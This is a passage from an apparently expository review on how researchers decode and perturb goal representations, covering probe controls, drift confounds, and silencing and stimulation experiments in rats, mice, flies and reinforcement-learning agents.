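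A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the larger one could have achieved this largely by memorising words. Making its hidden layer much smaller improved selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy.

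*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve the control task for every word seen in training, so the task may be too trivial to resemble real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probed network had random weights. Control accuracy, and therefore selectivity, depends on the network as well as the probe.

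For goals, the larger problem is that control tasks don't address correlated variables. Suppose an artificial agent has the same four destinations, but its activations signal only whether it will go left or right. A linear probe scores 50% on the destination. For the control task, the researcher gives each maze a random label from one to four. The probe can't recover these labels from direction, so it scores about 25%, and its selectivity is a respectable 25 points. A matched shuffle would show that the probe has found only direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the network encodes the target property. That is too strong if the target is correlated with another variable that is just as easy to decode.

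A separate check is to train the same probe on an untrained network of the same design. A network with random weights still preserves much of its input, so the probe may be able to read the cheese's position from it. For a decoder of the pursued goal, both the observations given to the untrained network and the probe's labels should come from the trained agent's runs, because an untrained agent wanders and has no destinations worth decoding. Similar scores on both networks suggest, but don't prove, that training added little. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on a version with untrained upper layers. On random labels, though, it scored about 65% on the trained layer and 76% on the untrained one. The probe had apparently relied more on recognising individual words in the untrained version, and more on what the network had learned in the trained one.

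Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used a stricter baseline for an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained probes on the raw board as well as on the activations, and the probes on the activations did far better. This is close to the condition Li and colleagues set for calling a representation learned. The smallest probes had 160 parameters and took only the activations for a single square as input, so they could do little computation of their own. Bush and colleagues also labelled the data by what the agent went on to do, which corresponds to labelling a rat's run by the well it visited rather than the well that held water.

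They tested the probes on levels from a separate set. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of puzzle-solving networks, also trained probes on 800 mazes and tested them on 200 others. It trained the probes that classify individual squares on 102,400 squares, or 128 per maze if they came from the same 800 mazes. Squares from one maze are not independent, so splitting them at random would let a probe identify a test maze from its training squares. Basu and colleagues' destination decoder used 27 time points from each run, and they likewise held out whole runs for testing. Shuffles should also keep squares from the same maze, or time points from the same run, together. Otherwise the estimated chance level will be too low.

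New mazes from the same generator still contain the same correlations, so the held-out mazes have to break the relevant one, as Basu and colleagues did when they tested their decoder on unseen approach directions. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) partly does this by testing probes on hard levels that a player can't solve greedily. On easier levels, a probe may appear to decode a long-term plan when it only predicts the obvious next push.

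### What a perfect score leaves open

An unmeasured correlate could explain a decoder's success even if the decoder identifies the destination on every run, including errors, from every starting point, and scores above every matched chance level. For instance, a probe on a language-model agent in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) could estimate the distance to the goal, but distance also determines the optimal value in that agent's grid worlds, so the probe may have been detecting value. A decoder's success also depends on the labels chosen. If Basu and colleagues had labelled each run with the current pair of wells, they would have been looking for the standing goal, as Golipour and colleagues later did.

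Nor does a perfect score show that the rats needed the decoded activity, which is why Basu and colleagues went on to disrupt it. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, provide an example in which readable information turned out to matter little. Their simulated agents received the goal as an input, in the form of a list of its distances from up to 256 landmarks in the maze. From this list one can calculate the distance from the agent's position s to the goal g without training a probe:

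d(s, g) ≈ minᵢ [ d(aᵢ, s) + d(aᵢ, g) ]

Here aᵢ is the i-th landmark, and the formula picks the shortest route through one of the landmarks. With exact inputs, it ranked faraway goals perfectly by distance.

The researchers then added noise to the largest quarter of the distances and trained new agents on these noisy distances. At the highest noise level, the calculated distances to faraway goals tended to fall as the true distances rose (correlation −0.41). In a large maze, the agents' success rate fell by only 6.4 percentage points with one learning algorithm and 5.1 with another, and neither drop was statistically significant. With five to eight training runs per condition, a real loss is still possible, especially for the first algorithm, which succeeded only about 30% of the time without the added noise.

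The agents may still have used the goal. The noise was fixed, so each goal kept its own distinctive list of numbers, and an agent could learn to use that list as an arbitrary label for the place. But a researcher who decoded exact distances from the original input and concluded that the agents used them to steer would probably have been wrong.

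## Telling apart the next destination, progress toward it and the standing goal

A rat running to well 8 has that well as its next destination, has completed some fraction of the trip, and is in a block of trials in which a certain set of wells gives water. Neural activity that tracks any one of these could look like a goal signal. But the three change at different rates, so a decoder trained on labels for one can miss the others completely.

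### Progress toward any goal

In *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024) recorded from the medial frontal cortex of seven mice on a maze of nine platforms. Four platforms gave water, one at a time and in a fixed order, and after the fourth the sequence started again. Each new task used a different sequence of platforms. Experienced mice had learned the loop so well that on the first trial of a new task they often went straight from the fourth platform back to the first.

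About 74% of the neurons were tuned to progress, meaning the fraction of the time between one reward and the next that had passed. For example, a neuron tuned to two thirds of the way through fires 6 seconds into a 9-second journey and 10 seconds into a 15-second one. The tuning stayed much the same whichever platform the mouse was heading for, and simple responses to speed, acceleration, elapsed time or distance didn't explain it.

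Progress also differs from value. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1, the value halfway through a journey is 0.81 if the journey has four steps and 0.66 if it has eight. Progress and value can therefore be separated by comparing short and long journeys, but not by averaging over journeys of one length.

A neuron that fires the same way on journeys to every goal carries no information about which goal the animal is pursuing. In the notation used earlier, I(r; g) is zero, however many such neurons we record. But a flexible decoder could still work out the destination by combining these neurons with others that signal the animal's start and current position. Suppose a rat has left well 3 and is now at well 5. If its progress neurons indicate 40%, the journey is five wells long and ends at well 8. If they indicate 67%, it ends at well 6. Decoding the destination therefore doesn't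 show that any neuron signals it.

Some of the neurons in El-Gaby's study did distinguish between goals, because they fired mainly on one of the four legs of the loop. When the goals moved, only 24% kept their preferred leg, about what is expected by chance with four legs. Many of these neurons fired after the mouse had made a fixed amount of progress through the task since a particular event. One fired about three legs after the mouse had collected water at platform 6, wherever it had been since. That looks like a memory of platform 6 rather than a signal for the next platform. But the activity of such neurons also helped predict whether the mouse would return to the place where the event had happened, even after the researchers accounted for its choices on the previous ten trials.

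Progress signals also appear outside frontal cortex. In *A Division of Labour Across Frontal–Entorhinal Circuits for Mapping Space and Behaviour*, Harris and colleagues (2026) report strong progress tuning in the lateral entorhinal cortex of mice doing the same task, while the medial entorhinal cortex mainly signalled location. In *A multiplexed striatal architecture for generalized spatial goal progress*, Takakuwa, Golipour and Ito (2026) report a similar signal in rats, in the nucleus accumbens, a reward-related area deep in the forebrain. The signal tracked the fraction of the journey's distance that remained, and a decoder trained on some journeys worked on new ones. It appeared when the rats had to remember where the goal was but not when a cue guided them there. The rats presumably expected water in both cases, so this is evidence against a pure value signal.

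### The same track, with the first goals restored

Golipour and colleagues designed their experiment around the standing goal. Their rats ran on a ten-well track like Basu's, but collected water at three wells. In each cycle they visited one end of the track, a middle well, the other end, and then the middle well again. The end wells never changed. The middle well stayed the same for a block of 4 to 15 cycles, changed for the second block, and changed back for the third, for example from well 4 to well 6 and back to well 4.

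The researchers recorded from the hippocampus in nine rats, the medial prefrontal cortex in three, and the nucleus reuniens, a part of the thalamus that connects the other two areas, in three. They trained a linear decoder to identify which of the two goal sets applied, using two seconds of activity from any point in the session, whether the rat was running or standing still. Decoding performance averaged 0.75 in the medial prefrontal cortex, 0.75 in the nucleus reuniens and 0.71 in the hippocampus (chance was 0.5). The decoder still worked while the rats stood licking at a well, although the theta rhythm in the hippocampus drops sharply at those times. After the middle well moved, the decoded goal set changed within one or two cycles.

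When the rat set off, its next destination could be decoded no better than chance from activity in the nucleus reuniens or the medial prefrontal cortex. The hippocampus did contain some information about the destination, in brief bursts of place-cell firing during the three seconds before a run to the middle well. These bursts traced paths that mostly lay between the rat and that well and rarely went beyond it. The paths moved with the well when its location changed.

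### Position and goal set on separate axes

The position map in the hippocampus barely changed between blocks. A position decoder trained on all three blocks together had an average error of 12.6 cm, and decoders trained separately on each block averaged 12.7 cm. Golipour and colleagues attribute this to position and goal set lying on nearly orthogonal axes.

Two imaginary neurons can illustrate this. Let p be a signal for position, and let s be +1 under the first goal set and −1 under the second. One neuron fires at a rate of p + s and the other at p − s. If p is 5, they fire at 6 and 4 Hz under the first goal set and at 4 and 6 Hz under the second. Each neuron's rate depends on both variables, but the sum of the two rates is 2p under either goal set, and their difference is 2s at every position. On a graph with one neuron's rate on each axis, a change of position moves the point along one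 diagonal and a change of goal set moves it along the other. The diagonals are perpendicular, so a decoder can read one variable without correcting for the other.

With hundreds of neurons, somebody has to find these directions. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which activity varies most, but it ignores what the variation is about, so a single component often mixes several variables. Linear discriminant analysis separates labelled groups but can distort the distances between them. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, describe a compromise. One first averages the activity over everything except one variable. Averaging over goal sets, for instance, leaves the part that depends on position. Then, for each such part X_φ, one looks for the matrices D and F that minimise

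‖X_φ − F D X‖²

Here X is the full activity, D compresses it to a few numbers, and F expands those numbers to reconstruct X_φ. The method treats each variable separately and does not force the resulting axes to be orthogonal.

In the hippocampus, the goal-set axis accounted for 4.9% of the variance and the two main position axes for 40.1%. The axes were nearly orthogonal even before the researchers made them exactly orthogonal. This is not very surprising, because two randomly chosen directions in a 200-dimensional space usually lie within about eight degrees of a right angle, and these recordings averaged 207 neurons. Real neurons are correlated, which makes chance alignment more likely than this calculation suggests. Still, near-orthogonality alone doesn't show that the brain has a special arrangement for keeping goal set and position separate.

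### What restoring the old goals rules out

In an experiment with only two blocks, the goal set would change once, so its effect would be confounded with anything else that differs between the first and second halves of the session, such as the rat getting less thirsty or the electrodes shifting slightly in the brain. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* warns that such slow drift can produce apparently significant correlations with unrelated signals. Testing on held-out trials doesn't solve the problem, according to *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, because those trials share the same drift. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* makes a similar criticism of the literature on neurons said to represent the value of actions.

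Restoring the first goal set in block 3 separates the effect of the goal set from the effect of time. Activity that changes steadily over the session should be further from its starting point in block 3 than in block 2, while activity that depends on the goal set should return to its block 1 pattern. El-Gaby and colleagues ran the same kind of test by repeating each day's first task at the end of the day. In that last session, 78% of the neurons preferred the same leg as in the first, compared with the 24% for new tasks.

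The test is less decisive once a decoder has seen all three blocks. Suppose two neurons only drift, at different times, and neither cares about the goals:

| Firing rate (Hz) | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Neuron 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Neuron 1 minus neuron 2 | −1 | 3 | −1 |

The difference between them rises and then falls, as a goal-set signal would. A linear decoder trained to separate block 2 from blocks 1 and 3 will find it, and with hundreds of neurons there are many such combinations. Golipour's main decoder was trained on segments from all three blocks, and their demixed analysis also pooled blocks 1 and 3. Blocks 1 and 2 were almost twice as far apart on the resulting axis as blocks 1 and 3, but the fitting procedure would favour that pattern even without a goal signal.

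To control for this, the researchers cut single blocks into three parts, labelled the first and third parts as one class and the middle part as another, and ran the same decoder. The decoder performed better on real goal changes than on these invented ones. For the hippocampal bursts before a run, for example, performance was 0.60, against 0.55 for the control. The control is probably a little lenient, because a third of a block leaves less time for drift than a whole block.

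A simple comparison of firing rates is more convincing, at least for the hippocampus. Among cells with little spatial tuning, the pattern of firing across the population correlated at 0.34 between blocks 1 and 3 but only at 0.23 between blocks 1 and 2. Drift would produce the opposite pattern, since blocks 1 and 3 are further apart in time, and no decoder had selected or weighted these cells. Place cells showed the same difference, but the researchers had selected them partly for being stable between blocks 1 and 3. For the other two areas, the best evidence against drift is how quickly activity switched after a goal change, because there is no reason to expect drift to speed up at that point.

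Training the decoder on blocks 1 and 2 only and applying it to block 3 would be a stricter test, and easy to add. In the table, that decoder would have to rely on neuron 1, the only one that changed, and would wrongly assign block 3 to the second goal set. It would also help to run more blocks in an unpredictable order, because when every session runs old, new, old, labels borrowed from other sessions are nearly the same as the real ones. With varied orders, researchers could compare the real labels with the borrowed ones. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* found that this was one of four methods that kept false positives near 5% in simulated data.

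### Goals or remembered rewards

Returning to the first goal set in block 3 also restores anything else that differed between the sets, including the rat's position. The rat stands and drinks at the middle well, which is well 4 in blocks 1 and 3 and well 6 in block 2, so in many of the two-second segments a decoder could identify the goal set from neurons that signal position. The control with invented classes doesn't address this, because the middle well stays the same within a block. The demixed analysis addresses it by comparing activity at matching positions, and the goal set was still decodable in all three areas.

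Memory is harder to exclude. In blocks 1 and 3 the rat has recently found water at well 4, and in block 2 at well 6, so neurons that record where water has been found would behave like neurons that represent the current goals. Golipour and colleagues argue that the signal reflects a discrete internal state rather than a fading trace of recent events, a distinction they take from Duvelle and colleagues. The signal is about equally strong all along the track and persists while the rat is still, which counts against a trace that fades within seconds. But a stable memory of which wells gave water would produce an equally steady signal. The speed of the switch doesn't rule out memory either, because in one or two cycles the rat visits the new middle well two to four times, which is plenty to update a memory.

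In Takakuwa's recordings, the nucleus accumbens encoded the distances to previous goals as well as to the current one, on orthogonal axes. When an expected reward did not appear, rats went back to searching at former goals. The rat brain evidently keeps old goals available while the rat pursues a new one, so a decoder could pick up either.

Testing without reward removes some of the ambiguity. In *Flexible goal learning involves coordinated population activity*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) moved two hidden food sites every day and let rats explore the maze without food for about 25 minutes, once before the day's learning and once after. They looked for neurons that fired most near the previous day's sites in the first session and near the new sites in the second, and found them in the hippocampus and the medial orbitofrontal cortex. In the first session, the rats had last found food at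 those sites a day earlier, so the firing there can't be a response to a meal a few minutes before, though it could still be a memory of a meal.

On the track, an experimenter could separate a record of recent rewards from a representation of the rat's goals by giving the rat free water at well 6 while well 4 remained the middle goal, much as Adams and Dickinson gave their rats a second food regardless of what they did. If the rat kept running to well 4, the record of rewards should change but the representation of goals should not. The experimenter could also train rats with two tones, one for each set of goals, and check whether the signal switches after the tone but before the rat drinks at any well.

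Even that wouldn't show that the activity represents wells. With only two goal sets per session, the decoder could succeed even if the activity carried just an arbitrary label for each situation. If the activity represents the wells themselves, moving the middle goal from well 4 to well 5 should change it less than moving it to well 7. Testing this would require more than two goal sets per session.

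### The next stop and the end of the trip

Basu and colleagues, working in the same laboratory with nearly the same track, could decode the next well from activity in the orbitofrontal cortex. This area may represent the next destination and the medial prefrontal cortex the standing goal, but the result does not establish that division.

In *Hierarchical Goal Representations Within Prefrontal Subregions for Navigation*, Shen and a co-author (2026) complicate this by recording from both orbitofrontal and medial prefrontal cortex while animals alternated between two final goals. The animals had to pass through the same intermediate stop on the way to each goal. Orbitofrontal neurons encoded the next stop, as in Basu's experiment, while medial prefrontal neurons encoded the final goal, even when the animal was still heading for the intermediate stop.

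That final goal changes from one trip to the next, so it isn't a standing goal in the sense used here. On the last leg it is also the next destination, which Golipour and colleagues could not decode from this area. Perhaps the medial prefrontal cortex keeps track of a final goal only when the animal has to remember it past an intermediate stop. Posture could also contribute, since Böhm and Lee found that a rat's head position revealed its goal whenever medial prefrontal activity did. The shared stop is still a good feature of the design because it keeps the next destination the same while the final goal varies, so a decoder for one can't succeed by detecting the other.

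### Subgoals and lasting objectives in an agent

Consider an artificial agent that has to fetch a key, open a door with it and then collect either cheese or a gem. While it walks to the key, "the goal" might mean the next junction, the key, or the cheese. Each needs its own labels and its own version of the return test:

| Variable | Label | Changes | Return test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan step | The junction the agent goes to next | Every few steps | The same junction again, later in the run |
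| Subgoal | The object it goes to next | A few times per level | A level that requires a second key |
| Lasting objective | What it collects over many levels | Once per block | Cheese, then gems, then cheese again |

Decoding the standing goal would require comparing moments when the agent is fetching the key but has different standing goals, like the shared stop in Shen's task. Decoding the next destination would require comparing moments when the destination differs but the standing goal is the same. Decoding progress requires levels of different lengths, because otherwise progress can't be distinguished from the number of steps taken.

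The number of independent examples also differs. If the objective changes every 500 steps, each 500-step block provides 500 activation patterns but only one example of an objective. Investigators therefore have to hold out whole blocks for testing, just as they hold out whole mazes or runs.

The return test is uninformative for a network with frozen weights and no memory, which can't drift because it computes the same activations whenever it receives the same input. A recurrent agent can drift, as can a language model whose input text keeps growing. For such an agent, the investigator shouldn't clear the memory between blocks, because that would also remove the drift the test is meant to expose. The investigator can also run a second copy of the agent for just as long without changing the objective, label its three blocks as if the objective had changed, and train the same decoder. This control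 covers the full length of the run, whereas Golipour's could use only thirds of a block.

Some lasting objectives can't be decoded this way. If training has fixed the agent's objective in its weights, the goal label is the same on every run, for example "cheese". The label's entropy H(g) is then zero, so a decoder has nothing to learn. The investigator would have to compare agents trained on different objectives, but unit 40 in one network need not correspond to unit 40 in another.

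In *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience*, Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues (2026) built an agent for El-Gaby's task that represents these variables separately by design. One level represents 105 locations in the maze, another represents the four stages of the loop, and the agent relearns the mapping between them whenever the goals move. Some of its units resemble the progress cells in mice. A version without the reusable loop, trained on two sets of goals, learned a separate cycle for each. A decoder for "third goal in the sequence" should therefore carry over to new goal locations in the first agent but not in the second, although both can follow the sequences they were trained on.

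Mouse frontal cortex seems to work differently from the first agent. Harris and colleagues looked for neurons that stayed tuned to the same stage of the loop across tasks, as a separate code for stages would require, and found no more than expected by chance. A trained network might not separate stage from place either. If a decoder for the stage fails at new goal locations, the network may still be tracking the sequence, with each stage tied to particular places.

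## Perturbing neural activity and reading the result

Basu and colleagues could predict from orbitofrontal activity which well a rat was about to run to, and Golipour and colleagues could tell from activity in other areas which set of wells was giving water. To find out whether a rat uses this information, experimenters change the activity and watch what the rat does next. They can't yet change a rat's goal signal without affecting anything else, and a rat can miss a well for many reasons, so the conclusions depend heavily on the experiment's controls.

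### Disrupting the orbitofrontal cortex during a run

Basu and colleagues first suppressed orbitofrontal neurons in four rats with a drug that acts only on neurons carrying an engineered receptor. The rats then ran to wrong wells more often, which is evidence that they need the orbitofrontal cortex to perform this task normally. But drugs of this kind work for an hour or more, long enough to affect a rat's memory of the wells, its interest in water and its choice of destination.

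Light allows much more precise timing. In three other rats, a virus made orbitofrontal neurons fire whenever light reached them through implanted fibres. This excited the neurons instead of silencing them, but it could still disrupt the goal signal, presumably because neurons that prefer different wells fired together. The researchers chose a light strength that reliably produced spikes without affecting the rats' movement. When they flashed the light for 40 seconds, errors increased immediately, then declined gradually after it stopped.

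They then used six-second trains of flashes that began either when the rat set off or when it started licking at a well. Trains that began at departure caused more errors than those that began at licking. The rats had largely recovered by the next run, so they hadn't forgotten which wells gave water. Heat from the light can't explain the difference either, because both conditions used the same light in the same rats.

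The experiment shows that the same stimulation does more harm while a rat is running than while it is drinking, but not that the start of the journey matters most. Golipour's rats averaged about 20 cm/s on a nearly identical track, and at that speed a run of five wells takes about five seconds. A six-second train that begins at departure can therefore cover the entire run. To show that the first second matters most, the researchers would have to compare much shorter trains at several points along the way. The analysis also treats nine sessions from three rats as independent. With one value per rat, the same test could not have produced a p value below 0.25.

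Suppose a stimulated rat leaves well 3 for well 8 and stops at well 6. Its goal may have changed to well 6, but it may also have lost track of how far it had run, or stopped because it no longer had a particular well in mind. If well 6 belonged to the previous pair, the rat may have fallen back on an older memory. Because all of these produce the same error, the researchers would need separate evidence that the rat was aiming for well 6, such as a destination decoder that indicated well 6 from the moment the light went off. These rats had only two tetrodes, next to one of the fibres, which is probably too few for such a decoder. The flashes also did not favour well 6 over any other well, so the experimenters could not have predicted even a real change of goal.

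### A weaker goal signal with no clear loss of accuracy

Golipour and colleagues found the opposite, a change in neural activity without a clear change in behaviour. They suspected that the hippocampus gets information about the current set of goals through the nucleus reuniens, so they silenced that area in four rats while recording from the hippocampus. The light-sensitive channel they used stays open for a while after the light goes off, so a quarter-second flash every five seconds was enough to silence the area for a whole session.

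A decoder using 150 hippocampal neurons identified the goal set 72.8% of the time in sessions without the laser and 65.6% in sessions with it (p = 0.015). The average error in decoding the rat's position did not differ significantly (10.9 cm without the laser and 11.9 cm with it). The neurons' average firing rate also stayed about the same.

An intervention is specific to the extent that it changes the activity in question and leaves other activity alone. By this standard, silencing the nucleus reuniens looks quite specific, at least within the hippocampus. However, position accounts for about eight times as much of the variation in hippocampal activity as the goal set does, so silencing that only made the hippocampus a little noisier could damage the weaker goal-set signal first.

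The rats made 89.5% correct choices without the laser and 86.5% with it (p = 0.519). The standard errors are 2.1 and 3.0 percentage points, so if one treats the sessions as independent, the data are compatible with a drop of about ten points, which would double the number of errors. The experiment rules out a collapse in performance, but a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

If there really was no effect, the silencing may have been too weak. Chance accuracy was 50%, so silencing removed about a third of the decoder's advantage over chance, and the rats may have managed with the remaining goal information. However, the bursts of place-cell firing before a run seem to have lost more of this information. A decoder could identify the goal set from these bursts without the laser, but with the laser it scored 58.4%, not significantly better than the 55.9% that drift alone might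 produce. If the rats had relied on these bursts to choose a well, they would probably have made more mistakes. An easy further check is whether the rats made more errors in the sessions where the goal signal weakened most, although ten laser sessions may be too few to tell.

Another explanation is redundancy. The medial prefrontal cortex also represents the goal set, and the orbitofrontal cortex represents the next destination, so a rat that normally uses its hippocampus may have relied on these areas instead. If so, silencing the nucleus reuniens while weakening one of these areas should impair performance more than the sum of the two separate effects.

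The third possibility is that this task makes no use of the hippocampal signal. Golipour and colleagues cite work on the same maze, with somewhat different rules, in which rats with hippocampal lesions learned and performed normally, so stronger silencing probably would not have changed much. The lesion result does not completely rule out redundancy, because a rat with a lesion has time to learn to do without its hippocampus. Suddenly silencing the whole hippocampus in rats that have already learned the task would be a better test.

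The third explanation seems the most likely. Only the middle well ever moved, and each time the rats found water already at the new location, so remembering one location may be all the task requires. Golipour and colleagues suggest that the hippocampal signal helps rats plan routes in more complicated places, but this experiment could not show that. In any case, the result concerns only the goal signal in the hippocampus, and the rats may still have needed the one in the medial prefrontal cortex.

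### Silencing the hippocampus before the rat sets off

Whether a rat needs its hippocampus may depend on how it solves the task. Gobbo, Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues therefore trained rats to find food in the same arena in two different ways (*Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task*, 2026). The arena was 1.6 metres square and contained six bowls of sand, or sandwells. Each day, one held food that the rats could reach. The rats had a few trials to discover which one, then had to find it again 90 minutes later.

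In the allocentric version, rats started from different sides of the arena, so they had to remember where the sandwell was in the room. In the egocentric version, rats started all of a day's trials from the same side, so they could remember where the sandwell was relative to their starting point, for instance far ahead on the right. These rats did their first 18 sessions behind curtains, which encouraged them to ignore the room.

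Gobbo and colleagues scored each trial as 1 − k/5, where k is the number of wrong sandwells the rat dug in before reaching the correct one. A rat that searches at random makes 2.5 errors on average and scores 0.5. After training, the first groups of rats scored 0.96 in the egocentric version and 0.95 in the allocentric version.

Similar scores don't show that the rats used different strategies, so the researchers ran four tests:

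- On some trials, none of the food was within reach. Both groups still dug mainly at the correct sandwell, so they weren't simply smelling which food they could get at.
- The researchers drew curtains around the arena and removed the landmarks inside it. Allocentric rats dropped to about chance, while egocentric rats did as well as before.
- They rotated both the starting side and the correct sandwell by 180°. Egocentric rats still found the food.
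- They started allocentric rats from a side that the rats hadn't used in that day's learning trials. These rats also found the food.

The last of these closely resembles the plus-maze test in which a rat starts from the opposite arm. Together, the tests are good evidence that the two groups relied on different information.

The researchers also imaged hippocampal neurons during the ten seconds before a rat left its start box. Many of the active cells had place fields at sandwells on the other side of the wall. In allocentric rats these cells mostly had a field at one sandwell, while in egocentric rats they often had fields at two or more. Cells with fields at the sandwell the rat would visit first were active more often than expected by chance, even before wrong choices and on the first trial of the day, when the rat could not know where the food was. As with the error runs on the ten-well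 track, the activity matched the rat's choice and not the location of the reward.

To find out whether rats need this activity, Gobbo and colleagues used a light-sensitive protein to silence the upper part of the hippocampus in a new set of rats. The light came on when a rat entered the start box and went off when it left. Allocentric rats chose significantly worse with the light on than with it off (p < 0.001), but egocentric rats did not (p = 0.99). Light had no detectable effect in either version on control rats, which had a virus that produced only a fluorescent marker. Each of the four groups had five to nine rats.

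Allocentric rats also took longer to leave the box, but they still performed better than chance. The silencing may have been incomplete. In anaesthetised rats, the light significantly suppressed just over half of the 48 neurons tested, and it did not reach the lower part of the hippocampus. The rats may also have reoriented once they were in the arena with the light off. However, leaving the light on for the whole trial made them only slightly worse, and the further drop was not significant (p = 0.12).

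This result is more specific than those of the two track experiments because the egocentric rats received the same light in the same part of the brain and could still remember that day's sandwell for 90 minutes, walk to it and dig. Silencing therefore didn't impair memory, movement or appetite in general. However, the allocentric task is arguably harder, as Gobbo and colleagues acknowledge, and harder tasks may be easier to disrupt. An intervention that impaired only the egocentric rats would answer this objection. The striatum, a group of structures deep in the forebrain, would be an obvious target, since earlier plus-maze experiments implicated it in repeating a learned turn.

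The experiment shows that rats need hippocampal activity before they set off if they navigate by the room, but it doesn't show whether they need the cells that represent their destination. The light silenced every kind of neuron it reached, including those that represent the rat's current location. An allocentric rat has to know which side of the arena it is starting from, while an egocentric rat doesn't, and the experimenters disoriented the rats before each trial. Silencing may therefore have made allocentric rats uncertain of their starting point while they still knew where the food was. The timing doesn't settle the question either, because the light was on for at least 35 seconds before the door opened, long enough for the rat to look around, recall the day's sandwell and choose.

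One could test this by checking where allocentric rats go when they make mistakes. A rat in the east box that believes it is in the south box should head for a predictable wrong place, while a rat that has lost its goal should search roughly at random.

### Making a mouse act as if it were somewhere else

Activity is sufficient for a behaviour if producing the activity causes the behaviour in a situation where it would not otherwise occur. Silencing experiments cannot show sufficiency. Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, came much closer to showing it by activating a few chosen place cells in mice.

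The mice ran on a wheel through a two-metre virtual corridor. To get sugar water, they had to stop between 160 and 179 cm, wait three seconds and lick at least three times. The trial ended if they licked more than ten times elsewhere or ran into the back wall. The researchers imaged about 600 hippocampal neurons per session and identified the place cells among them while the mouse ran. They then selected cells with fields in the reward zone, cells with fields near the start, or cells without a place field, and activated them with a laser for about a second whenever the mouse passed 105 cm.

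When the researchers activated reward-zone cells more than 50 cm before the reward zone, the mice licked more there (p = 0.0098, 12 sessions from eight mice). On average, only about 15 of the targeted cells responded. Licking increased more in sessions in which more of these cells responded, but the increase didn't depend on the total number of neurons activated. Activating cells without place fields didn't increase licking, although more neurons responded in those sessions, so a general burst of excitation in the hippocampus can't explain the effect.

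Activating start-zone cells instead made mice run past the reward zone more often, as if they believed they had further to go. This happened well after the laser had stopped, so the cells can't have been driving the running directly. Robinson and colleagues suggest that some mice were tracking the distance they had covered and that the stimulation set this estimate back. That explanation fits the overshoots well, but it fits less well with another finding from the same sessions, that mice sometimes stopped in the correct zone without licking in time.

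Of the four experiments, this one comes closest to testing sufficiency, but the stimulation seems to change where the mouse thinks it is, while leaving its goal the same. At 105 cm, the mouse is already on its way to the reward zone. If the reward-zone cells represented its destination, activating them should have had little effect, or perhaps made it run there more eagerly. Instead, the mouse did at 105 cm what it normally does on reaching the reward zone.

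The cells may have signalled reward rather than location. Robinson and colleagues estimate that only one or two of the cells activated in a typical session belonged to the rare type that follows a reward when it moves. These cells are an unlikely explanation, but they can't be ruled out completely, because activating just 15 cells is enough to change behaviour. Moving the reward before choosing which cells to activate would help to separate cells that signal reward from cells that signal location. The laser probably also activated some neurons above and below the imaged layer.

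Repeated stimulation also changed the mice. After several trials of reward-zone cell stimulation, they began to slow down before the point where the laser came on, and after the stimulation period many place fields had shifted toward the middle of the corridor. The early trials are therefore the best evidence of what the activated cells do before a mouse has learned from the stimulation.

### Writing in a chosen goal

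Neural activity can be necessary and sufficient for a behavior without representing its goal. For example, the nerve that controls a mouse's tongue is necessary for licking and may be sufficient for it, but it doesn't represent the water. The decisive experiment would be to induce the activity associated with a chosen destination in the animal's brain and test whether the animal goes there from any starting point.

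On the ten-well track, suppose the water is at wells 3 and 8. The experimenter has recorded a rat's orbitofrontal activity on runs from well 4 to well 6, in a block when those two wells gave water. The rat is now about to leave well 3 for well 8, and the experimenter replaces its activity with the recorded pattern. Where it goes depends on what the pattern carries:

| What the pattern carries | Where the rat should go from well 3 |
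|---|---|
| Destination | Well 6 |
| Direction and length of the run | Well 5 |
| Direction only, or expectation of water | Well 8, as usual |
| Nothing the rest of the brain can use | Well 8, or various wrong wells |

A rat that ran to well 6 once might have done so by accident. If it also ran to well 7 when it received the pattern for well 7, and reached both wells from several starting points, that would be very strong evidence that the patterns represented its goals.

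Nobody appears to have done this in rats or mice yet, but something similar has worked in fruit flies. *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* (Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied flies that walked on a ball and kept a constant direction relative to a bright bar. One group of neurons in the fly's brain lies in a row, and the position of the most active ones appeared to represent the direction the fly was trying to keep. To separate this from the direction the fly was facing, the researchers suddenly moved the bar by 90°. Activity in the fly's compass neurons shifted by about 90°, while the presumed goal activity stayed where it was until the fly turned back.

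They then used a laser to activate the goal neurons at one of two sites about half the row apart, which should correspond to opposite directions. The flies turned and walked in directions that differed by 166° on average, close to the predicted difference of about 180°. Control flies without the light-sensitive protein did not switch direction between sites. The same neurons had therefore passed both a decoding test that separated goal from heading and a test of sufficiency. However, the goal was a direction, not a place, and the direction assigned to each site varied from fly to fly.

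The fly's anatomy makes this much easier. Neighbouring neurons represent neighbouring directions, so a single spot of laser light produces a pattern that the fly's brain could have produced by itself. The rat's orbitofrontal cortex has no such order, and the pattern for a given well also changes throughout the run. In Basu's simulation, though, the activity at departure was enough to reproduce much of what followed, so an experimenter might only need to set the activity at the start of a run.

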